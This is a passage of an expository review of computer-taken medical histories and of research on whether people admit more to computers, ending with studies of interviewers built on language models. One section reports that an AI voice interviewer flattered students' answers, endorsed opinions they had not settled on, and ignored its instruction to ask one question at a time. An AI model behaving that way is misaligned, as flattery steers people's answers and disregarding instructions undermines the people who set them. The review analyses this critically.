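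The list is still useful when patients go through it on their own. The Seattle interviews took doctors an average of 34 minutes, which few clinics can spend on every new patient. Patients needed 32 minutes to complete the form, but it took none of the doctor's time.

Pecoraro and colleagues also found that agreement with the interview was lowest when patients had to write a list from memory: 65 percent for past hospital stays, 65 percent for medicines bought without a prescription, and 75 percent for allergies and bad reactions to medicines. Among the 71 questions about symptoms, only joint pain and night sweats fell below 80 percent. Bachman states that patients enter data with 94 to 97 percent accuracy, but the study he cites tested parents entering information about their children. The Seattle results suggest that accuracy differs widely between questions, which a single figure does not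 show.

### Why a longer history can contain more errors

A question can be quite accurate and still cause trouble if a program asks many like it. Specificity is the share of people without a problem who correctly answer "no". As an invented example, take a healthy person who answers 200 yes-no questions, each with a specificity of 95 percent. The expected number of wrong "yes" answers is

200 × (1 − 0.95) = 10

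The healthy person therefore appears to have about ten problems. If the errors are independent, the chance that the history shows no problems is 0.95 to the power of 200, or less than one in 25,000.

Now suppose a patient has eight of the 200 problems, and that a person who has a problem says so 90 percent of the time. The program records an average of 7.2 real problems and 9.6 false ones. A doctor asks the same patient 40 of the questions, which cover five of the eight problems, and gets equally reliable answers. The doctor records an average of 4.5 real problems and 1.75 false ones.

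The program's history is more complete than the doctor's, but only 2.7 of its roughly 10.5 additional entries are real. A researcher who counted the entries that appear in only one of the two records would credit all of the additional ones to the computer. The doctor has to find the real ones in the printout, and may learn to ignore it.

The figures are assumptions, and real questions may be more accurate. The false positives in Seattle suggest a specificity of around 98 percent, at least when judged against the patient's own later account. That would still produce about four false entries in 200 questions. The Lahey Clinic's experience suggests that doctors find more when they look more closely.

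Follow-up questions can reduce the number of false positives. If a second question tested every "yes" in the example, and healthy people also got it wrong 5 percent of the time, the ten false entries would fall to 0.5. But errors are rarely independent, because someone who misunderstands what wheezing means will probably misunderstand the next question about it too. Bachman says that branching interviews solve the problem of false positives. His better explanation is that a paper form lets patients report a symptom without saying how severe it is. The Mayo Clinic still got many false positives after three rounds of paper forms, each based on the one before. Bachman also says that branching interviews help because patients cannot leave a question unanswered, but forcing an answer doesn't make it correct.

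Extra positive answers are not always errors, either. Pecoraro and colleagues cite a British study of more than 18,000 men who answered questions about chest pain as part of a health screening. Twice as many men reported angina or a possible heart attack on a self-completed form as in an interview. If the additional reports had been mostly mistakes, the men who reported symptoms on the form should have been healthier on average than those who reported them to an interviewer. But reports from both methods were similarly associated with abnormal heart tracings and with death from heart disease within five years. Few other comparisons have such an independent standard.

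### Answers that change from one interview to the next

Researchers measure test-retest reliability, which is how consistently people answer when they take the same interview again. They do this because an answer that changes for no medical reason must have been wrong at least once.

Morris Collen and colleagues in California had patients sort about 200 questions on cards, then repeat the task 30 minutes later. Ninety-five percent of them changed fewer than 6 percent of their answers, but half an hour is short enough for people to remember what they said. In a Swedish study that Pecoraro and colleagues also cite, 89 outpatients answered 300 questions twice, a week apart. They kept 98 percent of their "no" answers but changed 17 percent of their "yes" answers to "no". In comparisons with doctors, the computer's advantage consists almost entirely of additional "yes" answers, which are the less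 stable kind.

Slack's group tested its last general interview in the same way. It had 232 questions for everyone and more than 6,000 further questions and explanations that appeared only in response to particular answers. Ten volunteers first read the main questions aloud and explained what they thought they meant. In *Test-retest reliability in a computer-based medical history*, Slack, Kowaloff and colleagues (2011) then had 48 patients of their Boston hospital take the interview twice over the internet, on average a week apart.

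Beth Israel Lahey Health's trial registration, *Patient Computer Dialog in Primary Care*, gives the detailed results. Answers to the 215 yes-no questions changed 6 percent of the time, and answers to questions with other sets of choices changed 13 or 14 percent of the time. Whenever an answer changed, the program asked why. Patients said they had clicked the wrong choice in 23 percent of cases and were unsure of the answer in another 23 percent. They said their health had changed in only 6 percent, and they gave no reason for nearly half of the changes.

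To judge single questions, the group used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>c</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)

P<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching answers, and P<sub>c</sub> is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance is important when a condition is rare. If one of 48 patients reports a rare disease in the first interview and a different patient reports it in the second, 96 percent of the answers match. But because almost everyone says "no", chance would also produce about 96 percent, and kappa is slightly below zero.

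Of the 215 questions, 96 had a kappa above 0.75, and for another 24 all patients gave identical answers both times. About 27 had a kappa below 0.40. Slack's group left 15 of these unchanged because more than 90 percent of the answers matched. According to the registration, the group chose the other 12 for rewording, but the published paper mentions only five revised questions.

These are good results for a long interview, and few general history programs have been tested so carefully. But reliable answers aren't necessarily accurate. A person who doesn't know they have high blood pressure will deny it both times, and a person who is embarrassed about their drinking may deny that both times too.

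### Histories that language models take

In the Boston study of AMIE, physicians judged whether each conversation was complete and found few gaps. Their ratings do not show whether the patients' answers were true or would have been the same a week later.

Simulated consultations are better suited to measuring accuracy, because an actor plays the patient from a script and researchers can check every fact against it. Roemer and colleagues mention one such experiment, in which specialists rated a version of AMIE above primary care physicians on 29 of 32 scales. But an actor with a script doesn't forget an operation or confuse two medicines, as real patients did in the older studies.

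Some of those errors will occur with any interviewer. A patient who believes treatment has cured their diabetes may deny having it to a language model just as readily as to a program with fixed questions. The weak results for lists in Seattle may matter even more, because a chatbot relies on open questions such as "What medicines do you take?" Unlike a paper form, a chatbot can follow up by asking specifically about painkillers or sleeping pills, but it may not do so for every patient.

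Language models can also introduce errors when they interpret answers. A program can store a pressed "yes" exactly, but when a patient types that their chest "feels funny sometimes", the model has to classify this as chest pain or not, and a misreading is recorded in the history like any other entry. On the other hand, if an interview with a model has fewer questions, a healthy person has fewer chances to answer one wrongly.

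Researchers could measure all this with the method from Seattle, by having a doctor take a full history after the chatbot and settle each discrepancy with the patient. Letting patients correct AMIE's summary is a limited version of this check. It can catch the model's misreadings, but not an illness that the patient has forgotten or never knew about.

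## Whether people admit more to a computer

Patients also leave out things they remember. A heavy drinker may understate their drinking to a doctor because of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people are more candid with a computer, usually by asking about drinking, drugs or sex both by computer and by another method, then comparing how many people say yes. Most studies found that people admitted more to the computer, but the size of the difference varies greatly, and few studies could check which answers were true.

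### Drinkers and blood donors

*Psychiatrists and a computer as interrogators of patients with alcohol-related illnesses* (1977), by Lucas's group, reports on interviews with 36 men on their first visit to a specialist alcohol clinic. Each man had one interview with a computer and one with each of two psychiatrists, all covering the same 72 items about how much he drank, his drinking habits and his symptoms. The computer and the psychiatrists agreed well, and the group estimated the error rate of each at 10 to 12 percent.

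However, the men reported heavier drinking to the computer. The median was 1.19 kilograms of pure alcohol a week when they spoke to one of the psychiatrists and 1.58 kilograms when they used the computer, or about 12 and 16 American standard drinks (14 grams each) a day. Men who go to an alcohol clinic have already admitted that they drink, so the amount was probably the main thing they could still play down. The higher figure is therefore likely to be closer to the truth, but the study had no independent measure of their drinking.

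In *Can a Computer Reliably Elicit an Alcohol History?*, Bernadt, Daniels and colleagues (1989) had a computer and a nurse each take the drinking histories of 102 patients, and a psychiatrist also interviewed 48 of them. The computer agreed with the nurse and the psychiatrist as closely as they agreed with each other. Agreement was better on yes-no questions than on how much and how often people drank. These results are reassuring about the program but are weak evidence of candor, because patients may have understated their drinking by the same amount to all three. Amounts are also hard to remember, so a patient may give two different figures without hiding anything.

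The strongest clinical claim for the computer comes from blood donation. Locke, Kowaloff and colleagues gave an eight-minute computer interview to donors at an American Red Cross center and a mobile blood drive (*Computer-based interview for screening blood donors for risk of HIV transmission*, 1992). The donors also completed the usual written questionnaire and face-to-face interview, and the researchers randomized the order for some of them. Of the 272 donors with complete data, 12 told the computer about behavior that risked HIV infection or symptoms compatible with AIDS. The usual procedure had not identified any of them. Only one of the 12 had used the confidential option to keep his blood from being given to anyone.

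The computer interview therefore found something in 4.4 percent of donors, compared with 0.13 percent (two of 1,536) for the standard procedure. Several things could have inflated this more than 30-fold difference. The researchers compared two whole procedures, so the computer's questions may have covered more or been clearer. The answers also had no effect on whether the Red Cross used the blood, so donors who knew this had less to lose by being frank.

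All 272 donors tested negative for HIV antibodies. The 12 may still have answered correctly, because most people who take a risk do not catch the virus, and an antibody test can miss a recent infection. But someone already ill with AIDS would normally test positive, so any donors who reported only symptoms almost certainly had them for some other reason and were false positives for the blood bank.

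### Experiments on sex and drugs

Survey researchers have run larger experiments, many of them with random assignment. In the best-known one, published in *Science* in 1998, Turner, Ku and colleagues randomly assigned 1,690 boys in the 1995 National Survey of Adolescent Males to answer either on a computer that played the questions over headphones (ACASI) or on a paper form they filled in themselves. Estimates of sex between males, injecting drugs and sex with someone who injects drugs were at least three times as high with ACASI.

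The Austin Chronicle's *About AIDS* (1998) reports that boys who used the computer were about four times as likely as those who took the written survey to report sex with another male, and 14 times as likely to report sex with someone who injected drugs. The two groups gave very similar answers about less stigmatized behavior, according to Education Week's *Survey Method Unveils More Risky Behavior* (1998). The lead researcher told the magazine POZ that researchers had always known that written surveys miss things, but "nobody thought the discrepancy was this large".

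The experiment compared a computer with a paper form, and no interviewer asked the questions in either group. It therefore did not test the conclusion of the same article, POZ's *Say What*, that boys are more at ease confessing to a computer than to a person. The headphones were there to help boys who read poorly, so some of the gap may come from boys who misread or skipped questions on the paper form. The largest ratios are also uncertain because only about a fifth of the boys, some 340, used paper. If 1 percent of them reported a behavior, that would be three or four boys.

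A smaller experiment from the same period had the opposite result. *An Evaluation of Computer-Assisted Self-Interviews in a School Setting* covers 368 adolescents in St. Paul, Minnesota, who answered questions in 1996 about drugs, sex, crime, self-harm and abuse. Those who used paper were more likely to report most of these behaviors than those who used a computer. Among the computer users, those who sat very close to others reported the least. A neighbor can read a screen more easily than a form on a desk, so a computer in a crowded room may offer less privacy than paper.

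Comparisons with a live interviewer often show larger differences. In *Comparison of Audio Computer Assisted Self-Interview and Face-To-Face Interview Methods*, Adebajo, Obianwu and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned 712 men who had sex with men and 328 men who injected drugs in Nigeria to one method or the other. Among the men who had sex with men, 16 percent of those questioned by computer reported injecting drugs in the past year, compared with 0.6 percent of those questioned by an interviewer. But the two methods gave similar results on HIV testing and on condom use the last time the men had sex with a man.

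The men in the other group had joined the study as people who injected drugs. About 76 percent reported injecting in the past month, whether a computer or an interviewer asked. But 13 percent reported sharing needles when a computer asked, compared with 5 percent when an interviewer did. As at the alcohol clinic, the method affected answers about a more damaging detail but not about what the researchers already knew.

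Fifty-three of the Nigerian men who had sex with men told the computer that they had injected drugs, but only 16 reported using cocaine and eight reported using heroin. The others may have injected something else, or some may have pressed the wrong key.

The effect was much smaller in a rural part of South Africa where a health survey had visited people every year since 2003. For *The impact of self-interviews on response patterns for sensitive topics* (2017), Harling, Gumede and colleagues interviewed 340 adults by one of four methods. Either an interviewer asked the questions and recorded the answers on paper or a tablet, or participants used the tablet themselves, with or without headphones. On the seven most sensitive questions, an average of 6.1 percent said yes when using the tablet themselves, compared with 4.2 percent when answering an interviewer. Over all 15 yes-no questions about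 sex, the researchers found no significant difference.

People who used the tablet themselves also skipped more questions, 6.5 percent compared with 4.4 percent. Part of this difference may come from the design, because the tablet displayed the option "Prefer not to answer" and interviewers did not read it out. The extra skipping cannot account for the extra admissions, because even if everyone who skipped because of the tablet would otherwise have said no, the 4.2 percent would rise only to about 4.3 percent.

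Harling and colleagues suspect that people had learned from long experience of the survey to keep their answers short. Some participants said they were relieved to have few partners to report, because each one led to more questions. A computer does not remove that motive, because a "yes" still leads to follow-up questions that take just as long.

### When people have a reason to say yes

Pressures other than social desirability also affect people's answers. In *Is Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interview (ACASI) Useful in Risk Behaviour Assessment*, van der Elst, Okuku and colleagues (2009) questioned 259 men and 139 women at a clinic near Mombasa, Kenya. The clinic was recruiting male and female sex workers for a long-term study to prepare for trials of HIV prevention. Each person answered the same questions twice on one day, once by computer and once through an interviewer.

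| Reported for the past three months | Who | To the computer | To the interviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected drugs | Men | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Took part in group sex | Men | 21.6% | 13.5% |
| Was raped | Men | 8.9% | 3.9% |
| Paid someone for sex | Women | 49.3% | 5.8% |
| Received cash for sex | Women | 87.1% | 95.7% |
| Received cash for sex | Men | 64.5% | 71.4% |
| Had anal sex | Men | 78.0% | 92.7% |

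People reported the behaviors in the first four rows more often to the computer. They reported the others, anal sex and selling sex, less often to the computer. These were the behaviors that qualified people for the study. Answers also varied with the order of the interviews. Of the 95 women who used the computer first, 16 denied receiving cash for sex, and 15 of those 16 then told the interviewer that they had. Of the 44 women who saw the interviewer first, only two denied it to the computer afterward.

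These women may have exaggerated to the interviewer because the study offered health care that was otherwise hard to get, or they may have misunderstood or mistrusted the computer. The figures do not show which. If they exaggerated, the computer drew more honest answers despite recording fewer admissions, and a researcher who assumed that more reports meant better data would draw the wrong conclusion.

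The figure of 49.3 percent for women who told the computer they had paid for sex is also suspect. Women's answers to the computer and to the interviewer agreed hardly better than chance (kappa 0.03). A woman who took "paid for sex" to mean that someone had paid her would have answered yes, and an interviewer could have cleared this up. This misunderstanding may account for most of the rise, which was the largest in the study.

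At least one unflattering answer was less common on the computer. About 14 percent of both men and women told the computer that they always drank alcohol before sex, while 40 percent of the men and 32 percent of the women told the interviewer the same.

### What the pooled studies found

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies. Weisband and Kiesler (1996), in *Self Disclosure on Computer Forms*, did this for 39 experiments published between 1969 and 1994. They expressed each result as an effect size, d:

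d = (average disclosure to the computer − average disclosure by the other method) / standard deviation

A d of zero means no difference, and a positive d means that people disclosed more to the computer. The average d was 0.33, or 0.21 without six studies that had unusual results. It was 0.62 when computers were compared with face-to-face interviews and 0.20 when they were compared with paper forms. If disclosure follows a bell curve, about 73 percent of the people interviewed face to face disclosed less than the average person at a computer, as did about 58 percent of those who filled in a paper form.

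The effect was also larger for sensitive questions (0.35) than for others (0.16), and larger among medical and psychiatric patients than among students or other adults. Both differences favor using computers to take medical histories. However, the definition of disclosure was broad and included consumers' complaints about products.

Weisband and Kiesler expected the effect to shrink as people got used to computers, and it did, though not steadily. The average was 0.63 for studies published up to 1982, 0.28 for the next four years, 0.44 for 1987 to 1991, and then lower again in the last three years. Familiarity may not explain the decline, because the effect was no smaller among students, who probably knew computers better than other adults did. Another possible explanation is that computer forms had come to look more like paper ones, but the researchers could not test this because few studies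 described their screens.

A later and much larger meta-analysis, Gnambs and Kaspar's (2014) *Disclosure of sensitive behaviors across self-administered survey modes*, compared computer and paper questionnaires that people filled in without an interviewer, using 460 results from more than 125,000 people. People reported more socially undesirable behavior on the computer. The effect was strongest for highly sensitive behavior and when people answered individually, which fits the result from the St. Paul classroom. Having the questions read aloud made no additional difference, which is evidence against poor reading as the main reason for the gap in the *Science* experiment, at least if those boys were like the people in other surveys.

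Two other meta-analyses found no advantage for the computer. Dodou and de Winter's *Social desirability is the same in offline, online, and paper surveys* pooled 51 studies with 16,700 participants. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, a later review by Gnambs and Kaspar, examined questionnaires answered on the web without supervision and found an average effect of 0.01.

The studies seem to contradict each other largely because they measured different things. Dodou and de Winter compared scores on social desirability scales. These scales typically consist of statements that are too good to be true of almost anyone, such as always being polite to everybody, so a person who agrees with many of them is probably exaggerating their virtues. The later review also covered scales of personality and psychological symptoms. Someone may exaggerate their good manners equally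 on paper and on a screen, but admit to sharing needles only on the screen.

So the computer's advantage seems to depend on the question and on how it would otherwise be asked. The advantage is largest when a person would otherwise have to admit something embarrassing face to face. It is smaller when the alternative is a private paper form, and it should be close to zero for the many medical history questions that embarrass nobody.

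### Whether more reports mean more truth

Most researchers who found more reports by computer have treated the higher number as the more accurate one. They have good reasons to think that people hold things back from interviewers. Turner and colleagues cite an estimate that women's answers in face-to-face surveys accounted for only 35 percent of the abortions performed in the United States. Van der Elst and colleagues mention a South African trial of a product meant to prevent HIV infection, in which almost 80 percent of the women said in a computer interview that they had deliberately misinformed an interviewer at least once. Because that figure also comes from a computer interview, it cannot prove that people tell computers the truth.

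A higher number can also contain more errors. The share of people who report a behavior is

reported share = p × a + (1 − p) × e

where p is the share who really engage in it, a is the share of those people who admit it, and e is the share of everyone else who say yes by mistake. As an invented example, suppose that 10 percent of people have used a certain drug. With an interviewer, 60 percent of the users admit it and nobody else says yes, so the survey reports 6 percent. In a self-interview, 85 percent of the users admit it, but 1 percent of the others press the wrong key or misunderstand the question. The survey then reports 8.5 + 0.9 = 9.4 percent.

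The result changes a great deal if the behavior is rarer. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 people, first with 100 users among them and then with ten.

| Reports per 1,000 people | 100 users | 10 users |
|---|---|---|
| To an interviewer | 60 | 6 |
| To the computer, true | 85 | 8.5 |
| To the computer, false | 9 | 9.9 |
| To the computer, total | 94 | 18.4 |

In the first case, the computer's total is much closer to the truth than the interviewer's, and 25 of its 34 additional reports are true. In the second case, the computer counts three times as many users as the interviewer, but only 2.5 of the 12.4 additional reports are true, and its estimate is further from the truth than the interviewer's. A doctor who relied on these answers would be wrong about more than half of the patients who said yes.

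An error rate of 1 percent is realistic. In the repeated interviews at Slack's hospital, patients said that about 0.7 percent of their answers to yes-no questions were wrong clicks. But interviewers also mishear and misrecord answers, so the example is a little unfair to the computer.

In the *Science* experiment, boys gave similar answers on computer and on paper about less stigmatized subjects. This does not rule out wrong clicks, because an extra percentage point would hardly show in answers about common behavior. But boys also tick the wrong box on paper. Mistakes could explain the gap on more stigmatized subjects only if they were much more common on the computer, and nothing in the published figures suggests this.

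The better way to settle the matter is to compare the answers with a biological marker, a laboratory sign of the behavior itself. Phoo, Lobo and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of the ACASI Mode to Other Survey Modes*, reviewed 20 studies from Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, three of which included such tests. Two kinds of test detect traces of semen. If a woman says she has had no unprotected sex in the past two days but the laboratory finds semen in her sample, her answer was probably wrong. Another test detects infection with a sexually transmitted herpes virus.

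The three studies allowed five comparisons between ACASI and face-to-face interviews. In three of the comparisons, answers conflicted with laboratory results about equally often by either method. In a Ugandan study, answers given to the computer conflicted more often. In a South African study, answers given to the interviewer conflicted more often, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Women in the South African study who used the computer had more than six times the odds of reporting more than one partner, but their answers were at best slightly more accurate on the one question the laboratory could check.

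Phoo and colleagues, who did not use laboratory tests, found that the computer's advantage depended on the topic. People reported forced sex more often to the computer in all eight comparisons, and having several partners more often in ten of 14. Health workers encourage condom use, so "yes" is the answer that looks good. If the computer made people more candid, fewer should report using condoms. Fewer did in seven of 16 comparisons, more did in seven, and two showed no difference.

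The laboratory evidence is thin. The semen tests cover only the past couple of days, and they can expose a false denial but not a false admission. They can't check answers about drinking or needles. Harling and colleagues also cite recent experiments with biological markers that found little difference in accuracy between self-interviews and interviews by a person. The British study of chest pain gives better grounds for trusting additional reports, but few men have a reason to hide chest pain. For sexual behavior, the evidence that people admit more to a computer is much stronger than the evidence that their answers are more accurate.

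### When the computer holds a conversation

All of these experiments used questions written or recorded beforehand. Whether people also admit more to a language model is much less certain, because the studies so far have mostly measured the quality of answers about subjects such as jobs and opinions rather than admissions. *When the Interviewer Is a Bot* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in earlier research, chatbots drew more informative answers to open questions than ordinary web forms did. More recent interviewers built on language models obtained answers comparable to those from human interviewers, at much lower cost.

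Zhang's team built an interviewer from an OpenAI voice model released as a preview in June 2025, and had it interview 15 American university students about their use of AI tools. A researcher then talked with each student about the experience. Five felt more comfortable or more willing to share because they did not feel observed or judged. One described the exchange as "more anonymous", although a researcher was on the video call.

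Others made less effort. One student said they "just didn't feel the need to delve deeper" into the answers. The median answer had about 18 words both with the model and with the researcher afterward, so the students were not simply saying less to the model. But the two conversations covered different subjects, and no group answered the same questions from a person or a form. The study shows that some people feel freer with such an interviewer, but not that they reveal more to it.

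The model's behavior may also have kept the answers shallow. It asked for an example or more detail in only 21 of its 428 turns (4.9 percent). It often praised students' answers and sometimes agreed with opinions they had not yet settled on. A recorded question in a survey about drugs gives no sign of approval or disapproval, but an interviewer that reacts to every answer can show people which answers are welcome. Social desirability bias could then return even without a human interviewer. The researchers present their figures as a snapshot of one version, and newer models may behave differently.

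The model also asked two or more questions at once in 28.7 percent of the turns that contained a question, despite instructions to ask one at a time. Students often answered the first and ignored the rest. This matters little in a conversation about AI tools, but a patient asked about alcohol and then drugs in the same turn could avoid the drug question by answering only the first. The South African tablets recorded every refusal as a refusal, whereas a question skipped in conversation leaves no such record unless the model detects the omission and asks again.

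## Why people tell a machine more

Unlike a patient facing a doctor, a patient answering questions on a tablet can be alone in the room, see no reaction to their answers, and take as long as they like, and the answers seem private. Any of these differences could explain why people admit more to a computer, and simply comparing a computer with an interviewer cannot show which ones matter. The cause matters for AI because a chatbot that converses like a person may preserve some of these conditions and lose others.

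### The fear of being judged

*It's Only a Computer* (Gratch, Lucas and colleagues, 2014) tested whether believing that nobody is listening is enough to make people tell more. Gale Lucas, a social psychologist who is not the Lucas of the alcohol study, led the team at the University of Southern California. They recruited 239 adults through the advertising website Craigslist, and all of them talked with Ellie, a virtual woman on a screen who conducts spoken interviews about mental health. The interview began with easy questions, such as where the person came from, moved on to symptoms such as poor sleep, and ended with more cheerful subjects. Ellie nodded, asked for more detail and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

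The experimenter told some participants, chosen at random, that Ellie was an AI program. The experimenter told the others that Ellie was like a puppet, and that a colleague in another room would see and hear them and choose what it said. Whatever participants had been told, in some sessions a hidden operator decided when Ellie spoke, nodded or asked a follow-up question, and in others the program ran by itself, so some people were wrong about whether an operator was listening. Nobody else was in the room in any session, and the experimenter assured everyone that the system preserved their anonymity.

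Afterward, participants completed questionnaires. One measured how much they had feared that the interviewer would think badly of them. Another measured impression management, the effort to look good, by how strongly they agreed with flattering statements such as "I never regret my decisions". A third measured how easy they found the system to use.

| Average score | Told: a program | Told: a person | Really a program | Really a person |
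|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a bad opinion | 16.5 | 18.6 | 18.0 | 17.2 |
| Impression management | 56.3 | 59.8 | 58.4 | 57.7 |
| Ease of use | 72.5 | 68.5 | 67.2 | 73.9 |

People who believed they were talking to a program were less afraid and tried less hard to look good. Whether a person or a program was actually in control made no significant difference to either result, although people found the automatic version harder to use, probably because it made more mistakes. One participant who had heard about the colleague next door said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

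The effects are modest. The published effect size for fear is 0.75 standard deviations, but the averages and the test statistic imply about 0.4. The effect size for impression management is 0.37, and that result is right at the usual threshold of statistical significance. The team also excluded 85 of the 239 people. In 21 sessions the operator had learned what the participant believed, and most of the other excluded participants had given the wrong answer when asked who controlled Ellie. These exclusions weaken the randomization, because people who doubted that a person controlled Ellie may have differed from those who doubted that an AI did.

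The questionnaires also recorded how people felt, not how much they revealed. For the journal version of the study, the researchers also analyzed the video recordings. *Virtual humans inspire patients to open up, USC study suggests* (Abrams, 2014) reports that people showed more intense sadness when they thought only a computer was present. This is better evidence because it does not depend on what they said about themselves. But everyone spoke to Ellie, so the experiment can't show that a virtual interviewer draws out more than a doctor or a plain questionnaire. An unseen stranger listening from the next room may also inhibit people more than a doctor they know.

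Two other findings support this explanation. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) ran mock job interviews that differed only in whether the interviewer was labeled a human or a computer. Participants tried harder to impress the interviewer labeled human, although they described the interviewer and their own feelings the same way under either label. Gratch and colleagues also describe an older survey technique in which an interviewer asks a question aloud and the respondent writes the answer on a sheet that is then sealed in an envelope. People answer more honestly this way, even though the interviewer sits opposite them and somebody will read the answer later. This suggests that people most fear an immediate reaction.

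### Privacy, pace and the missing face

Many people say they liked a computer interview because it was private. Adebajo and colleagues asked 94 of the Nigerian men who had used the computer what they liked most about it, and 47 percent said privacy. For *Perceptions of Audio Computer-Assisted Self-Interviewing (ACASI) among Women* (2010), Estes, Lloyd and colleagues talked with 30 HIV-positive women in Chicago and Philadelphia who had answered questions about sex and drugs by computer. One said that "nobody [knows] exactly what you are putting down". The people in the room didn't know, but the researchers kept the answers and repeated the questions over 18 months to measure changes in behavior.

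Privacy and freedom from judgment are hard to separate in such accounts. *Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) covers mothers who had begun taking their questions to language models instead of Facebook groups. Some distrusted the groups' anonymous posts because administrators can still see who wrote them. But one said that even with her identity hidden, negative comments "can easily break me".

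Oates, Crichton and colleagues (2022), in *Audio, video, chat, email, or survey*, varied anonymity directly by randomly assigning 154 people to answer sensitive questions online by video, audio, email, chat or survey. They designed one of the two chat versions to make people feel identifiable. They found little evidence that the method affected the answers, but with seven groups of about 22 people each, they could have detected only large differences. Their pilot study had already made them doubt that people value anonymity as much as researchers expect, because many participants gave their name or personal email address even though the chat platform had strong privacy protection.

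Texting lets people pause before an awkward answer without having to explain the silence, but the effect of this control over pace is harder to test. In *Precision and Disclosure in Text and Voice Interviews on Smartphones*, Schober, Conrad and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 634 iPhone users to answer 32 survey questions by text or voice, with a human interviewer or an automated system. People disclosed more sensitive information by text, whether a person or a program was asking. They also rounded fewer of their numbers, which suggests that they took more time to think.

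But besides slowing the pace, texting prevents people nearby from overhearing the answer and hides the interviewer's tone of voice. Schober and colleagues point out that extra time can also help someone think of an evasive reply. The experiment shows that text is a good medium for sensitive questions, but not how much of the benefit comes from the slower pace.

The sense that nobody is there seems to depend partly on whether the interviewer has a face. *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* reports an experiment in which 235 people each answered questions from a human interviewer face to face, a computer playing recorded questions, or one of two animated interviewers on a screen. All four versions used the same interviewer's voice, and the animated faces copied that interviewer's movements. On most of the ten questions where the voice-only computer and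 the human interviewer had produced different answers, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to any of the faces, human or animated.

A drawn face may therefore be enough to make people more guarded, even when they know a program is asking. But the researchers' choice of questions favors this conclusion. They selected questions that people had already answered differently for the voice-only computer than for the human interviewer, usually by disclosing more to the computer, and some of those differences may have been due to chance.

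In the experiment reported in *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents*, participants had opposite reactions to the same animated interviewer, and their reactions were related to how willing they were to disclose.

### When a more human interviewer helps

Other researchers have found that people open up more when a computer behaves like a person. Their work builds on the observation that people apply social rules to computers, such as being polite, even though they know computers aren't people. One such rule is reciprocity. If an acquaintance confides something, most people feel they should confide something in return.

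*Intimate Exchanges* (Moon, 2000) tested whether people exchange personal information with a computer as they do with an acquaintance. Consumers were more likely to reveal intimate information when the computer had first offered information about itself, and the order of the questions also made a difference. In a second experiment, such an exchange also affected how people later behaved toward the computer. Kang and Gratch, in *People Like Virtual Counselors That Highly-Disclose About Themselves*, compared virtual counselors that revealed highly intimate things, less intimate things or nothing about themselves. People liked the most revealing ones best and felt more strongly that somebody was there. Since a program has no private life, anything intimate it reveals about itself has to be invented.

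A program can also build rapport. *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which virtual interviewers built more rapport when they nodded or said "mhm" at suitable moments than when they did so at random. The team then tested whether rapport makes people disclose more than anonymity alone does. They asked members of the Colorado National Guard, who had just returned from a year in Afghanistan, about three symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder. The guard members answered on the army's official form, on an anonymous computer version, and in conversation with a virtual interviewer much like Ellie.

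The 24 people with complete data reported six symptoms in total on the official form, eight on the anonymous form and 19 to the virtual interviewer. The interviewer's questions were worded differently, so the team repeated the comparison with 126 current and former service members, using identical wording on the anonymous form. This time people reported an average of 1.21 symptoms to the interviewer and 1.05 on the form, a much smaller difference that was not statistically significant.

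Almost all of this difference came from people with few symptoms on a separate questionnaire. They reported an average of 0.53 symptoms to the interviewer and 0.17 on the form. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the interviewer could detect people whom ordinary screening misses. But false positives would produce the same pattern, because people with few symptoms have the most "no" answers that could be wrongly counted as "yes". Two coders decided whether each spoken answer in the interview counted as a symptom. One answer they counted as avoidance described leaving early and trying not to talk to certain people, which many healthy people do. Everyone had also completed the anonymous form first, which may have reminded them of things they then told the interviewer. No clinician examined the participants, so the study cannot show which answers were right.

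Better conversation can also make people less candid. In *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018) had a chatbot question students about their health and drinking. They varied whether it had a face and whether its replies fitted what the student had just said. If a student named a war film, a chatbot with relevant replies might comment on war films, while one without them would give everyone the same remark about a nice movie. On the sensitive questions, students gave more flattering answers to the chatbot with relevant replies. The face had a weaker effect.

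The "sensitive" topic, drinking, was only slightly more sensitive than the other, health. On a six-point scale, 138 other students had rated how comfortable they would be answering truthfully about each topic, and the averages were 4.67 for drinking and 5.16 for health. Any effect of better conversation on students' answers about drinking may be stronger for more shameful subjects, but the experiment did not test this.

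The two lines of research conflict because an interviewer that seems to understand answers gives people a reason to explain themselves, but also seems able to disapprove of what they say. Which effect is stronger may depend on the question. Rapport probably helps most when people have to describe an experience, such as a nightmare. When the answer is a number that looks good or bad, such as how many drinks someone had, there is little to explain and the fear of judgment may matter more. The balance may also shift over time. Gratch and colleagues mention a study in which patients gave increasingly flattering answers to a virtual human over repeated conversations, while those who used a text system became less concerned with looking good.

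### Interviewers built on language models

Most users of language models report less fear of judgment, even though the models converse far better than the chatbot in the drinking experiment and so might be expected to bring that fear back. *A Conditional Companion* (2026) is based on interviews with people who have mental health disorders and use language models. Eleven of them valued having an outlet that did not judge them, and several were more willing to tell a model sensitive thoughts than to tell a therapist. One had withheld information from a therapist. *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026) describes a trial of a health behavior program in which participants wrote in the program's diary about the death of a relative and about anxiety. One was comfortable doing so "because it is not an actual person".

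These people had chosen to use such a system or agreed to try one, and someone who felt judged by a chatbot would be less likely to take part. They were also comparing the model with friends and therapists, not with a form or a less human chatbot.

Phone surveys support a more cautious conclusion. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) tested an AI system that called people and asked about subjects including personal finances, crime and violence. Most of those who answered a follow-up survey felt at least as comfortable with the AI as with a human interviewer, but that includes everyone who saw no difference. Nobody in the first round preferred the AI, and only six people did in the second.

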